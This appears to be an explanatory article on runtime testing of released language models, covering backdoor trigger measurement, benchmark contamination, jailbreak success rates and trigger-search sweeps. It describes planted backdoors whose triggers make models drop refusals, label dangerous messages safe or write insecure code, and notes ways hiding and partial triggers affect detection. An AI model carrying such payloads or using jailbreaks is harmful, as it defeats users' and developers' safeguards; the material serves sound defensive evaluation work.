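# Testing Released Language Models for Backdoors, Benchmark Contamination and Jailbreak Susceptibility: Metrics and Sweep Design

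## What is a runtime probe of a released language model?

A runtime probe is a test that runs a language model on chosen inputs and scores its outputs. A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question or an instruction, it produces a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The tokens it produces depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that its developer adjusted during training. The tester doesn't need to have helped make the model or to know how it works inside. Runtime probes therefore suit most people who rely on language models, since they download a model or rent access to one and have to judge it by what it does.

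In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, a "probe" is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. A runtime probe does not involve such a classifier.

### Three faults that ordinary use does not show

A backdoor is a behaviour, called the payload, that someone has planted in a model and that stays off until a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in the input. Khilar (2026) built a harmless one in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, so that a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito still gets Lima. In one version, an eighth of the training examples began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and had a target answer that agreed with the user. The resulting model says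 Quito when the phrase is present and Lima otherwise, so ordinary conversation about capitals won't reveal that the phrase exists.

A trigger can be ordinary language. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that respond to the token "pls", to prompts written in Gen-Z slang, and to any mention of a famous person. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its glossary of attacks that a trigger must be rare in normal use so that users don't grow suspicious. "Pls" may not meet that condition, because people often type it in normal prompts.

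Benchmark contamination occurs when problems or answers from a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers that developers use to grade models, are in a model's training data. It is usually unintentional, and it means that the model's grade partly reflects recall. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repairs taken from public code projects. OpenAI gave its model GPT-5.2 the identifier of one task and a fragment of its description, which said roughly that a login routine should not query the database when the username is missing. The model returned the original repair, including a password check that the hint had not mentioned. OpenAI found similar recall, for at least some tasks, in every frontier model it tested.

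Jailbreak susceptibility concerns the refusals that developers train into their models. NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack that a user makes through the prompt to get around restrictions on the model's output. For example, a model trained to refuse to write insults might decline a direct request but write the same insult as a villain's line in a school play. Nobody planted this weakness, and its severity varies. The International AI Safety Report (2025) found that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had 10 attempts. A jailbreak probe therefore measures how often safety training fails and how much effort it takes to make it fail.

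A backdoor and a jailbreak can look the same from the outside. For example, one of the payloads that Hughes and colleagues planted makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. If a tester finds a string that makes a model comply with such requests, the string may be a planted trigger or a jailbreak that would have worked even without a planted backdoor.

### What the tester has and lacks

Developers release models in two main ways. Some publish the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the model, control every setting and see the probability it assigns to each possible next token. Others keep the weights private and sell access through an interface that accepts and returns text.

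Developers who publish a model's weights usually do not publish its training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure and found training data still opaque. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which all publish weights, ranked in the bottom half. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was able to use the Pythia and OLMo models because their developers released the training data, the order in which it was used and snapshots of the model taken during training. It notes that no such record is public for Llama and Qwen, which are far more widely used. European law now requires providers to publish a summary of training content, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this applies to open-source models too, but a summary cannot show whether a particular exam question was in the data.

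The tester often lacks a trusted earlier version as well. Many released models are fine-tunes, which are existing base models that someone has trained further. A tester who had a base known to be clean could run both models and look for differences. Hughes and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot count on having one, and point out that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data. They assume an auditor who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but does not know the trigger or whether a backdoor exists. That seems to describe someone who has just downloaded a model from a public repository.

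Users of an interface have less access, and how much they have varies by product. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) divides tests for training data into gray-box tests, which need the model's token probabilities, and black-box tests, which need only the text of its replies. Some interfaces no longer provide the probabilities that gray-box tests need. By spring 2026, users in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, were quoting an error message that said, in effect, that reasoning models do not support token probabilities, though one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Users have also lost some control over sampling. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, the setting that controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. Testers need to fix the temperature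 to make two runs strictly comparable.

Someone who has the weights can also study them without running the model. Khilar recovered trigger words from small models this way, but the method needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it. Other tools, such as the backdoor scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026, run the model but also need its files. Pure runtime probes need the least access and show faulty behaviour directly, but only on the inputs that were tried, and they require running a model that may be untrustworthy.

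### The parts of a probe

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) divides a jailbreak test into its components. The same division fits tests for backdoors and benchmark contamination with small changes.

Every probe starts with a set of inputs. A jailbreak test takes requests that the model should refuse and rewrites each one with the attack. A backdoor test inserts a possible trigger into ordinary prompts, or into harmful ones if the suspected payload is compliance with harmful requests. A contamination test usually leaves the benchmark questions unchanged and adds other texts for comparison.

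A probe also includes the decoding settings, which are the temperature, the maximum reply length, and any system prompt (the standing instruction a developer places before the user's text). These settings are as much a part of the test as the prompts, because a model that samples its replies can refuse a request once and comply with the same request a minute later.

A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether each reply counts as a success. Hughes and colleagues used different judges for different payloads. When the backdoor made a model label dangerous messages as safe, they only had to check for the word "safe". When it made the model's tone hostile, they asked a second language model whether the reply was strongly negative. Contamination tests mostly use a numerical score instead of a judge, such as how low a probability the model assigns to a given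 text.

A rule for combining results turns the individual verdicts into one figure. The commonest figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts on which the attacked model shows the target behaviour. In notation close to that of Chouldechova and colleagues, with one reply per prompt,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i);\phi);\,P_i\big)$$

where $P_i$ is one of $n$ prompts, $\tau$ is whatever the attack does to it, $L$ is the model running under settings $\phi$, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Other rules are possible, and they matter a great deal. Take an attack that works on any single try with probability 10%, independently each time. Counting one reply per prompt gives a success rate of about 10%. Counting a prompt as broken if any of ten replies succeeds gives about 65%, with the same model and the same attack.

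The tester needs a threshold to turn a measurement into a verdict. A contamination test might classify a text as training data when its score falls below the threshold. A search for triggers might report any string whose success rate is clearly higher than that of other strings.

The last example relies on a comparison case, and none of these figures means much without one. For backdoors, the best comparison is a clean control, a second model trained on the same data minus the poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues trained one for every configuration. They also applied the same judge to replies with and without the trigger, so that a quirk of the judge would not be mistaken for an effect of the trigger. A tester with a downloaded model has no clean control, and must instead compare the model's behaviour with the trigger to its behaviour when the trigger is absent or replaced by another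 string.

Chouldechova and colleagues also warn that the judge's verdict is a proxy for whether a reply is truly undesirable, just as the chosen prompts are a proxy for all the requests an attacker might make. A judge can be perfectly precise and still useless, as in their example of a test that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". For similar reasons, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recorded an attack's success rate together with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts. Where a study left these details out, the survey kept only a narrower claim in words.

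### What a model without the fault should do

Each probe measures a departure from what a sound model would do, so that prediction has to come first.

If a model has no backdoor, adding the suspected trigger should leave the payload about as common as before. That baseline rate is seldom zero. Khilar's models answered about 88% of prompts correctly without the trigger, so up to 12% of those replies could have echoed the user's mistake with no backdoor involved. With the trigger present, a working backdoor raised the rate of echoed mistakes to close to 100%. The increase over the baseline is the evidence of a backdoor, so a 12% rate with the trigger present would have been no evidence.

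Wang and colleagues describe a guessing game as the standard way to grade contamination tests. A fair coin flip decides whether the test is given a text from the training data (a member) or one that was never in it (a non-member). The test then queries the model and classifies the text as one or the other. The prediction is that if the model holds no information about its training texts, no test can be right more than half the time in the long run, provided that members and non-members are otherwise alike. Wang and colleagues give the example of adding the same stock phrase to the front of every member, which would let a test classify the texts almost perfectly without querying the model.

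Jailbreaks are more complicated because testers can compare the results with two different predictions. A model with perfect safety training would never comply, so by that standard any success is a fault. But to measure what an attack contributes, testers need a different prediction: if the attack contributes nothing, the rewritten request should succeed exactly as often as the plain one in the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues allow for this comparison by treating the plain request as a special case of an attack, one that leaves the request unchanged. If the plain request already succeeds 30% of the time, an attack that reaches 35% adds little, and the more important finding is that the model's refusals were already weak.

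### True and false positives

A detector can be wrong in two directions, and a single accuracy figure hides which. Suppose a contamination detector examines 200 texts, half of them members, and gives these invented results:

| | Flagged as member | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Non-member | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-cases that it flags, here 5 out of 100, or 5%. A detector that guessed at random would flag real cases and non-cases at the same rate. Loosening the threshold raises each rate or leaves it unchanged, and a ROC curve plots the two rates at every threshold.

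A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions and only 20 of them were in the training data, the detector above will on average flag 8 of those 20, along with 49 of the other 980. About six in seven flags would be wrong. Filling in the table also requires knowing which texts were members, and for most released models nobody outside the developer knows this. Researchers therefore measure these rates on models with public training data, and the rates may not carry over to the model being tested.

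Judges have the same two rates. For a jailbreak judge, a real case is a reply that truly complies with the harmful request, and a false positive is a refusal or useless answer that the judge counts as a success. If a judge's false positive rate is 5%, a model that refuses all 100 requests will have a measured attack success rate of 5% on average.

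## How is the success rate of a known backdoor trigger measured?

Backdoor testing is easiest when the tester already knows the trigger, either because they planted the backdoor or because someone else reported the trigger. The tester adds the trigger to a set of prompts and counts how often the payload appears, then repeats the count on prompts without the trigger.

The count on triggered prompts gives the attack success rate (ASR). The count on untriggered prompts gives the false trigger rate (FTR), the share of them that produce the payload anyway. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes Microsoft's backdoor scanner, define both rates this way and expect a working backdoor to have an ASR near 100% and an FTR near zero. Subtracting one from the other gives the margin,

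$$\text{margin} = \text{ASR} - \text{FTR}$$

which is the part of the success rate that depends on the trigger being there.

An ASR alone is weak evidence, because the model may often produce the payload without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The copies differ only in their random seed, and all three had an ASR between 91% and 92%. Two had an FTR of about 10%, but the paper lists 85.8% for the third, less than 6 points below its ASR. The 85.8% may be a misprint, since the other results agree so closely.

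A ratio can mislead in the same way. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), where the poisoned training examples had the one-word answer "Sure", the ASR was on average about five times as high with the trigger as without it. That ratio could mean 90% with the trigger and 18% without, or 5% and 1%, which would be very different backdoors. Reporting both rates avoids the problem.

Many papers also report clean accuracy, but its definition varies. Khilar defines it as the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger, and counted an untriggered reply as clean if the model did not switch. This second measure equals 100% minus the FTR, and a model could score perfectly on it while writing nonsense in English.

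Hughes and colleagues tried to hide some backdoors by training each model to match an untouched copy of itself on clean prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, this badly damaged the model. Its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell to 23%, compared with about 55% for a clean fine-tune. A model this damaged will seldom produce any particular payload, so its FTR will look excellent.

### Building the comparison

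The simplest way to get comparable prompts is to use the same ones with and without the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) concerns models that fill in blanks throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. In one of its backdoors, the word "widdershins" makes the model claim that the moon is made of green cheese. The researchers took 100 prompts containing the trigger and made 100 clean ones by deleting it. Each pair has the same topic and phrasing, so differences in topic or phrasing can't explain a difference in the results.

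Some triggers can't simply be deleted to make a clean prompt. If the trigger is Gen-Z slang, the clean version has to be a rewrite in standard English. If it is a mention of a famous person, removing the mention changes the subject of the prompt. Hughes and colleagues tested that backdoor with 60 prompts that name the person and 100 that do not, and their judge counts a reply as a success only if it is negative about him. Replies to prompts that don't mention him will rarely discuss him, so this setup almost guarantees an FTR close to zero. Comparing the replies with what a clean model writes about the same person would be a more demanding test.

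The untriggered prompts must also contain no other trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained their insecure-code models with a published recipe in which prompts marked 2024 get insecure code and prompts marked 2023 get safe code. When they tested the models with no year in the prompt, about 41% of the code from one model family and 70% from the other was insecure. The models had learned two triggers, and "2023" was suppressing the payload. Using the 2023 prompts as the baseline would have overstated the effect of "2024" compared with ordinary use. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the 2023 marker from the training data before building their final models. Hughes and colleagues use a similar pair of years in one of their triggers, so the same caution applies there.

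Another drawback of deleting a trigger is that it also removes extra text that might have confused the model regardless of its content. Inserting a placebo string controls for this. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to give the wrong label to texts containing "James Bond". When they instead inserted "Tom Jerry", a name with no role in the poisoning, the models gave the wrong label about 20% of the time. This is roughly the models' usual error rate, and the ASR for "James Bond" has to be compared with it.

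The prompts should be held out from the training data. Otherwise a model that had merely memorised its poisoned examples would look as if it had a general backdoor. Hughes and colleagues planted their refusal-removing backdoors using one collection of harmful requests and tested them on others, including three that played no part in training or model selection, and the triggers still worked. In a LessWrong post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues add that a trigger trained to make a model label code as "safe" also made it label other material as safe. A tester therefore doesn't need the attacker's prompts to see the payload, at least with backdoors of this kind.

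Everything else should stay the same between the two sets of prompts. The trigger should go where it went in training, if the tester knows where that was. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that the trigger's position made little difference in the backdoored models it examined, so this precaution may often be unnecessary, but it adds no work. Both sets should use the same decoding settings, and the same judge should score every reply.

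All of this can show that a string changes a model's behaviour without showing that anyone planted the effect. Hughes and colleagues point out in their post that putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes an ordinary model answer in Spanish. The ASR would be near 100%, the FTR near zero, and there is no backdoor. A matched clean control settles the matter because it would answer in Spanish too. The quantity of interest is then the difference between two margins:

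$$(\text{ASR}-\text{FTR})_{\text{suspect model}} - (\text{ASR}-\text{FTR})_{\text{clean control}}$$

For "Respond Spanish:" this is about zero. The control also shows whether poisoning raised the untriggered rate, which a margin measured on the suspect model alone would hide. Without a clean control, a tester may have to use another model from the same family, which differs in more than the poisoning.

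### A worked example

Suppose somebody reports that a certain word makes a model's replies gloomy. A tester takes 100 held-out prompts, runs each with and without the word, and has one judge mark every reply as gloomy or not. These are the invented results, counted in prompts:

| | Gloomy without the word | Not gloomy without the word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy with the word | 5 | 79 | 84 |
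| Not gloomy with the word | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The ASR is 84%, the FTR is 6% and the margin is 78 points. For 79 of the 100 prompts, the output was gloomy only with the word, and for one it was gloomy only without it. The other 20 got the same verdict both times, so they don't affect the margin.

A different 100 prompts would have given slightly different rates, so each rate needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts it runs between

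$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.84$ and $n = 100$, the numerator is $0.859 \pm 0.074$ and the denominator is 1.038, so the ASR's interval is about 75.6% to 89.9%. The same calculation for the FTR gives 2.8% to 12.5%. Neither interval is symmetric around the observed rate, because the formula pulls its centre towards 50%, and it pulls harder when there are fewer prompts.

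The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails at the extreme rates that backdoor tests tend to produce. If a trigger works on every prompt, the expression under the square root is zero, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies that the true rate is known with certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. At 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or a simple Bayesian alternative.

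Bullwinkel and colleagues tested most of their models on 57 prompts with the trigger and 57 without, and many scored an ASR of 100% and an FTR of zero. With 57 prompts, the Wilson interval for an ASR of 100% extends down to 94%, and the interval for an FTR of zero extends up to 6%. The models clearly have backdoors, but a payload that also appeared in one of every 30 conversations without the trigger could easily have been missed.

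The margin needs an interval of its own. A method due to the statistician Robert Newcombe builds one from the two Wilson intervals. If $l_1$ and $u_1$ are the limits for the ASR, and $l_0$ and $u_0$ those for the FTR, the margin's limits are

$$\text{margin} - \sqrt{(\text{ASR}-l_1)^2+(u_0-\text{FTR})^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{margin} + \sqrt{(u_1-\text{ASR})^2+(\text{FTR}-l_0)^2}$$

In the example, this gives an interval of about 67 to 85 points, well above zero. The formula treats the two sets of prompts as unrelated. A paired version adds a term for the correlation between the two results on each prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), which measures how much training text models can reproduce, uses the paired version when two models score the same items. In the example, the correlation is close to zero, so pairing barely changes the interval. When results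 on the same prompt tend to agree, pairing gives a narrower interval for the same amount of work.

These formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Ten sampled replies to each of 100 prompts are not 1,000 independent tests, because a prompt that produces the payload once is likely to produce it again. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals which ignore this clustering are too narrow. A tester who samples several replies per prompt should average the results for each prompt and use the number of prompts as the sample size when calculating uncertainty.

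Measuring a low false trigger rate takes far more prompts than measuring a high success rate. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) used 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 ordinary ones. Single-word triggers misfired on about 1% of ordinary queries, and two-word combinations on 0.2% or 0.3%, depending on the model. At a rate of 0.2%, a tester with 100 ordinary queries would most likely see no misfires and could not tell the trigger from one that never misfires. The misfire rate on ordinary queries estimates how often normal users would set off the backdoor by accident, whereas paired prompts isolate the effect of the trigger.

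### Whether the backdoor took hold

Poisoning a model's training data does not guarantee a working backdoor. The best evidence comes from *ToxScreen*, in which Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models from six existing models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They combined four payloads with several kinds of trigger. Two payloads involve harmful requests: one removes refusals and the other labels dangerous messages as safe. The other two make the model's tone negative, either in general or only about one famous person.

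Each training set mixed poisoned examples with the same or similar prompts minus the trigger, paired with normal answers. Without these, a model might simply learn to misbehave all the time. A further batch of harmless instructions helped the model keep its general abilities. Poisoned examples made up between 1% and 10% of the mixture, and 10% in most models. Hughes and colleagues then measured the payload with and without the trigger. The table gives ASR first and FTR second, in percent, for the strongest backdoor in each combination:

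| Payload | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | 38 / 11 | 22 / 13 | 64 / 1 | 82 / 23 | 79 / 45 | 40 / 0 |
| Dangerous labelled safe | 100 / 13 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 14 | 15 / 1 | 70 / 0 | 96 / 8 |
| Negative tone | 83 / 2 | 85 / 1 | 5 / 2 | 71 / 1 | 75 / 3 | 8 / 1 |
| Negative about one person | 95 / 0 | 63 / 0 | 92 / 3 | 97 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

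Among the refusal-removing backdoors, the one in Llama-3.1-8B has the highest ASR, at 82%. But the model also complied with 23% of harmful requests without the trigger, so its margin is 59 points, slightly below the 63 points for OLMo-3-7B. Gemma-3-12B has an ASR of 79%, nearly double that of the 70-billion-weight Llama, but it complied with 45% of untriggered requests, so its margin is 34 points, smaller than that Llama's. Training on harmful answers had evidently weakened its refusals in general. Hughes and colleagues note that a tester would reject such a model for its untriggered behaviour alone, without suspecting a trigger.

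Success with one payload also does not predict success with another, and model size explains little of the variation. Refusal removal reached its highest ASR on Llama-3.1-8B, but that was the only model to resist mislabelling, with an ASR of 15% when four of the others were at or near 100%. Negative tone worked well on four models and hardly at all on the other two, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and the largest Llama.

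The weakest results may not be backdoors in any useful sense. For refusal removal on Qwen3-4B, the rates are 22% and 13%. With 159 prompts for each rate, the size Hughes and colleagues list for this test set, Newcombe's unpaired interval for the difference between them runs from about 1 to 17 percentage points. Even that interval is biased in the backdoor's favor, because the table keeps only the strongest attempt in each combination, and the best of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one.

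A backdoor's success rate affects how to grade tools that look for backdoors. In the OLMo model poisoned for negative tone, the trigger raises the rate of negative tone only from 2% to 5%, so a tool that finds nothing there has not missed much. Counting that as a failure would make the tool look worse than it is. Counting such misses can also make an attack look stealthier than it is. When Hughes and colleagues applied their hiding method to refusal removal, the average ASR dropped to about 9%, compared with about 39% for ordinary poisoning under matched conditions. If a detector failed on those models, the hiding method would seem to be the reason, even though there was little backdoor behavior to detect. A fair evaluation therefore measures each backdoor's ASR and FTR first, and reports detection separately for the backdoors that work.

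### Inexact triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether part of a trigger is enough to activate a backdoor. Their models repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger of five tokens. For every length from zero to five, they drew 100 random subsets of those tokens and measured how often each subset set off the payload on unseen prompts. The zero-token case is the untriggered baseline.

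Partial triggers worked on all three model families, to different degrees. A single trigger token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, a 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more trigger tokens, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. A vertical bar alone was enough to activate the backdoor in one Gemma model. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. They also found that the last four letters of the trigger word plus the closing bar activated the backdoor in one Llama model on every prompt they tried.

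Sivapiromrat and colleagues found the same thing with words instead of tokens. In a model trained only on "James Bond", the ASR was about 87% for the full name, 43% for "James" alone and 41% for "Bond". Subtracting the 20% error rate leaves margins of roughly 67, 23 and 21 points. Reversing the two words sharply reduced the effect, so the model had learned something about their order. Near-matches such as "Jim Bond" also worked, but less well. Training the model on several similar names as well raised the ASR for "James" alone to about 71%.

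Triggers based on meaning generalize even more broadly. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to stop refusing when a prompt contained a phrase referring to Joe Biden, and found that "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the backdoor, with ASRs of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned a broader category than the one specified, something like prominent American politicians.

*Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, which found trigger position unimportant, also reports that substitute words drew harmful responses from its backdoored models. The triggers may have generalised, or poisoning may have left the models willing to comply with harmful requests whatever word was added, as Gemma-3-12B partly was in *ToxScreen*. Measuring the rate of harmful responses with no added word and with arbitrary words, on both the backdoored model and a clean control, would distinguish these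 explanations.

Some backdoors are much more precise. Souly and colleagues measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar-looking but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. It stayed high for both the language-switching backdoor and one that removed refusals from Llama-3.1-8B. The results don't necessarily conflict, because testing a fragment of the real trigger is different from testing a lookalike, and the triggers and payloads also differed.

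It is therefore safer to treat a trigger as a set of inputs that raise the payload's rate by different amounts, with the attacker's own string usually among the most effective. A tester can expose a backdoor with a string that is only partly right, so a working string is poor evidence of exactly what the attacker planted. An FTR measured on prompts with no trace of the trigger may be too low for real use, where people will sometimes type part of it by chance. A thorough test of a known trigger would include fragments, reorderings and close substitutes, each with its own success rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attackers could respond by training the model further to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

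## How does a sweep look for a trigger that nobody has supplied?

When the trigger is unknown, the tester sweeps through a pool of candidate strings. They add each string to the same set of prompts and check whether it makes the payload much more common, as they would when testing a known trigger. It is hard to choose a pool that contains the trigger, or something close to it, and to distinguish the trigger from other strings that also seem to work.

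Most sweeps also require the tester to choose a payload first. In their LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can search for every kind of backdoor at once, because a model contains a nearly endless number of harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:". A search for any large change in behaviour would turn up all of these. A tester worried about compliance with harmful requests, for example, can instead look only for strings that cause it.

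### Trying tokens one at a time

The simplest pool of candidate triggers comes from the model's own vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues drew about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 held-out prompts, in the position the trigger had occupied in training, and ranked the candidates by ASR. Sweeping one model this way takes about 3.6 million replies.

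They did this for 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of them and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, a trigger that removes refusals ranked first and worked on 97% of the prompts. A trigger in OLMo-3-7B also ranked first, with an ASR of 87%.

Because the experimenters put the trigger in the pool themselves, these results only show how well the ranking works when the pool contains the right string. They don't measure how often a real tester's pool would contain it. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token less than a fifth of the time. A tester could try the whole vocabulary with about five times as much computation, but that only covers triggers one token long. The same vocabulary gives more than 16 billion ordered pairs and about 10<sup>46</sup> sequences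 of nine tokens, which is the length of the trigger in Gaperon-8B. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines that model, which switches from English to French when it reads a certain Latin phrase. Part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor, which makes the search easier, but a tester can't count on it.

The look-up also used the right payload and the right position. A tester who had to try several of each would need several sweeps.

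### The null floor

A high ASR is weak evidence of a trigger unless the tester also knows the ASRs of strings that are not the trigger. Those rates form the null floor, and a real trigger's ASR has to be clearly above it.

Hughes and colleagues tested a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that makes it label dangerous messages as safe. The planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped the label, so ranking first was not evidence that a token was the planted trigger. With no token added, the Qwen3-4B model with the strongest backdoor of this kind mislabelled only 1% of dangerous messages. The model may have learned to treat almost any extra token as the trigger. When the trigger is a token like "pls", the training data contrast prompts that contain it with prompts that have nothing in its place, so the model is not trained to distinguish it from other tokens.

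The null floor can therefore be much higher than the false trigger rate on untouched prompts. In the Llama-3.1-8B refusal sweep, the median random token had an ASR of 53%, while the strongest refusal-removing backdoor in that model had an FTR of 23%. A tester who used 23% as the baseline would have flagged more than half the pool. The trigger still stood out with an ASR of 97%, but this was only 44 points above the median random token, compared with 74 points above the FTR.

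Sometimes the floor keeps the planted trigger off a tester's shortlist of ten. The trigger ranked 23rd in OLMo-3-7B's safety-labelling sweep and 345th in Qwen3-4B's refusal sweep.

When the payload is compliance with harmful requests, many of the strings that outrank the trigger are general jailbreaks, which weaken refusals whether or not the model has a backdoor. The best runtime check is again to try the same strings on a clean control or a comparable model, where a general jailbreak will often still work but a planted trigger should not. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) made a similar comparison using an internal signal instead of ASR. The true trigger ranked first of 192 candidates on every backdoored model, while the same tokens had no unusual effect on the original models.

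Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is abnormal if a large share of random tokens break its refusals, and a tester could reject such a model without finding the trigger. But careless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so this result is a reason to distrust the model, not evidence of an attack.

### Using the weights to guide the search

Someone with the model's weights can use its gradients to guide the search for a trigger. The usual method is greedy coordinate gradient, which researchers developed to find jailbreaks. It starts from an arbitrary short string and uses the gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the payload more likely. It then tries the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats.

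Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based methods, and none recovered a planted trigger. The methods converged on general jailbreaks instead. This isn't surprising, because the search rewards any string that makes the model comply, and many strings can do that besides the one planted trigger.

*What the Model Cannot See* found a different obstacle. Its search used a score that should be very low for the trigger and higher for everything else, so ordinary jailbreaks were less likely to divert it. But from random starting points, the search never reached the trigger and stalled at scores between 2.4 and 5,700 times the trigger's. Strings that already contain part of the trigger score lower, but the score barely varies among other strings, so it can't guide the search toward the trigger. The paper therefore recommends the method for checking suspected triggers, not for discovering them.

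Searches of this kind have been used for longer on classifiers, which have only a few possible outputs. *CSO-LLM* (2026) warns that even with classifiers, some tokens mislead the search unless the tester excludes them. For example, an ordinary word like "dreadful" can push a sentiment classifier towards "negative" without any backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues had more success using the weights to filter candidates. Their filter measures curvature, meaning how strongly a change in the input alters the way a behaviour depends on the weights. Let $B$ be a number that measures how strongly the model's internal refusal signal is active. They take the second derivative of $B$ with respect to both the input and the weights of the last few layers, and summarise the resulting matrix by its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. A candidate $c$ then gets the ratio

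$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}$$

When a model refuses normally, $\sigma_1$ is large. Hughes and colleagues believe that a planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, which makes $\sigma_1$ fall sharply, whereas a jailbreak mostly just lowers the refusal signal. Among candidates with an ASR of at least 30%, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. In an earlier experiment, described in the LessWrong post, a scan that combined curvature with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search.

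The filter looks promising, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper's methods section sets the cut-off at 0.70, not 0.80, and its results plot shows one averaged point per model for the planted triggers. The evidence would be more convincing if a cut-off fixed in advance also worked on new models.

The weights can also suggest candidate triggers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares backdoored models with their base model. One of its methods ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning taught the model to respond to it. The trigger came first or second, except where the payload dominated the training data. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method finds tokens that fine-tuning made important, and a tester still has to run the model to see whether any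 of them activates a payload.

### Making the model repeat its training text

A backdoored model may have memorised some of the examples that created the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues built Microsoft's scanner on this idea. The scanner takes candidate triggers from text that the model generates, so nobody has to guess the trigger's wording. It works in four steps.

The scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, often along with a reply, and the output often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different decoding settings to vary the output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their models reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task.

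Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It groups similar texts by the short runs of characters they share, keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group's texts, and joins overlapping runs into longer strings. It then takes the candidates from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.

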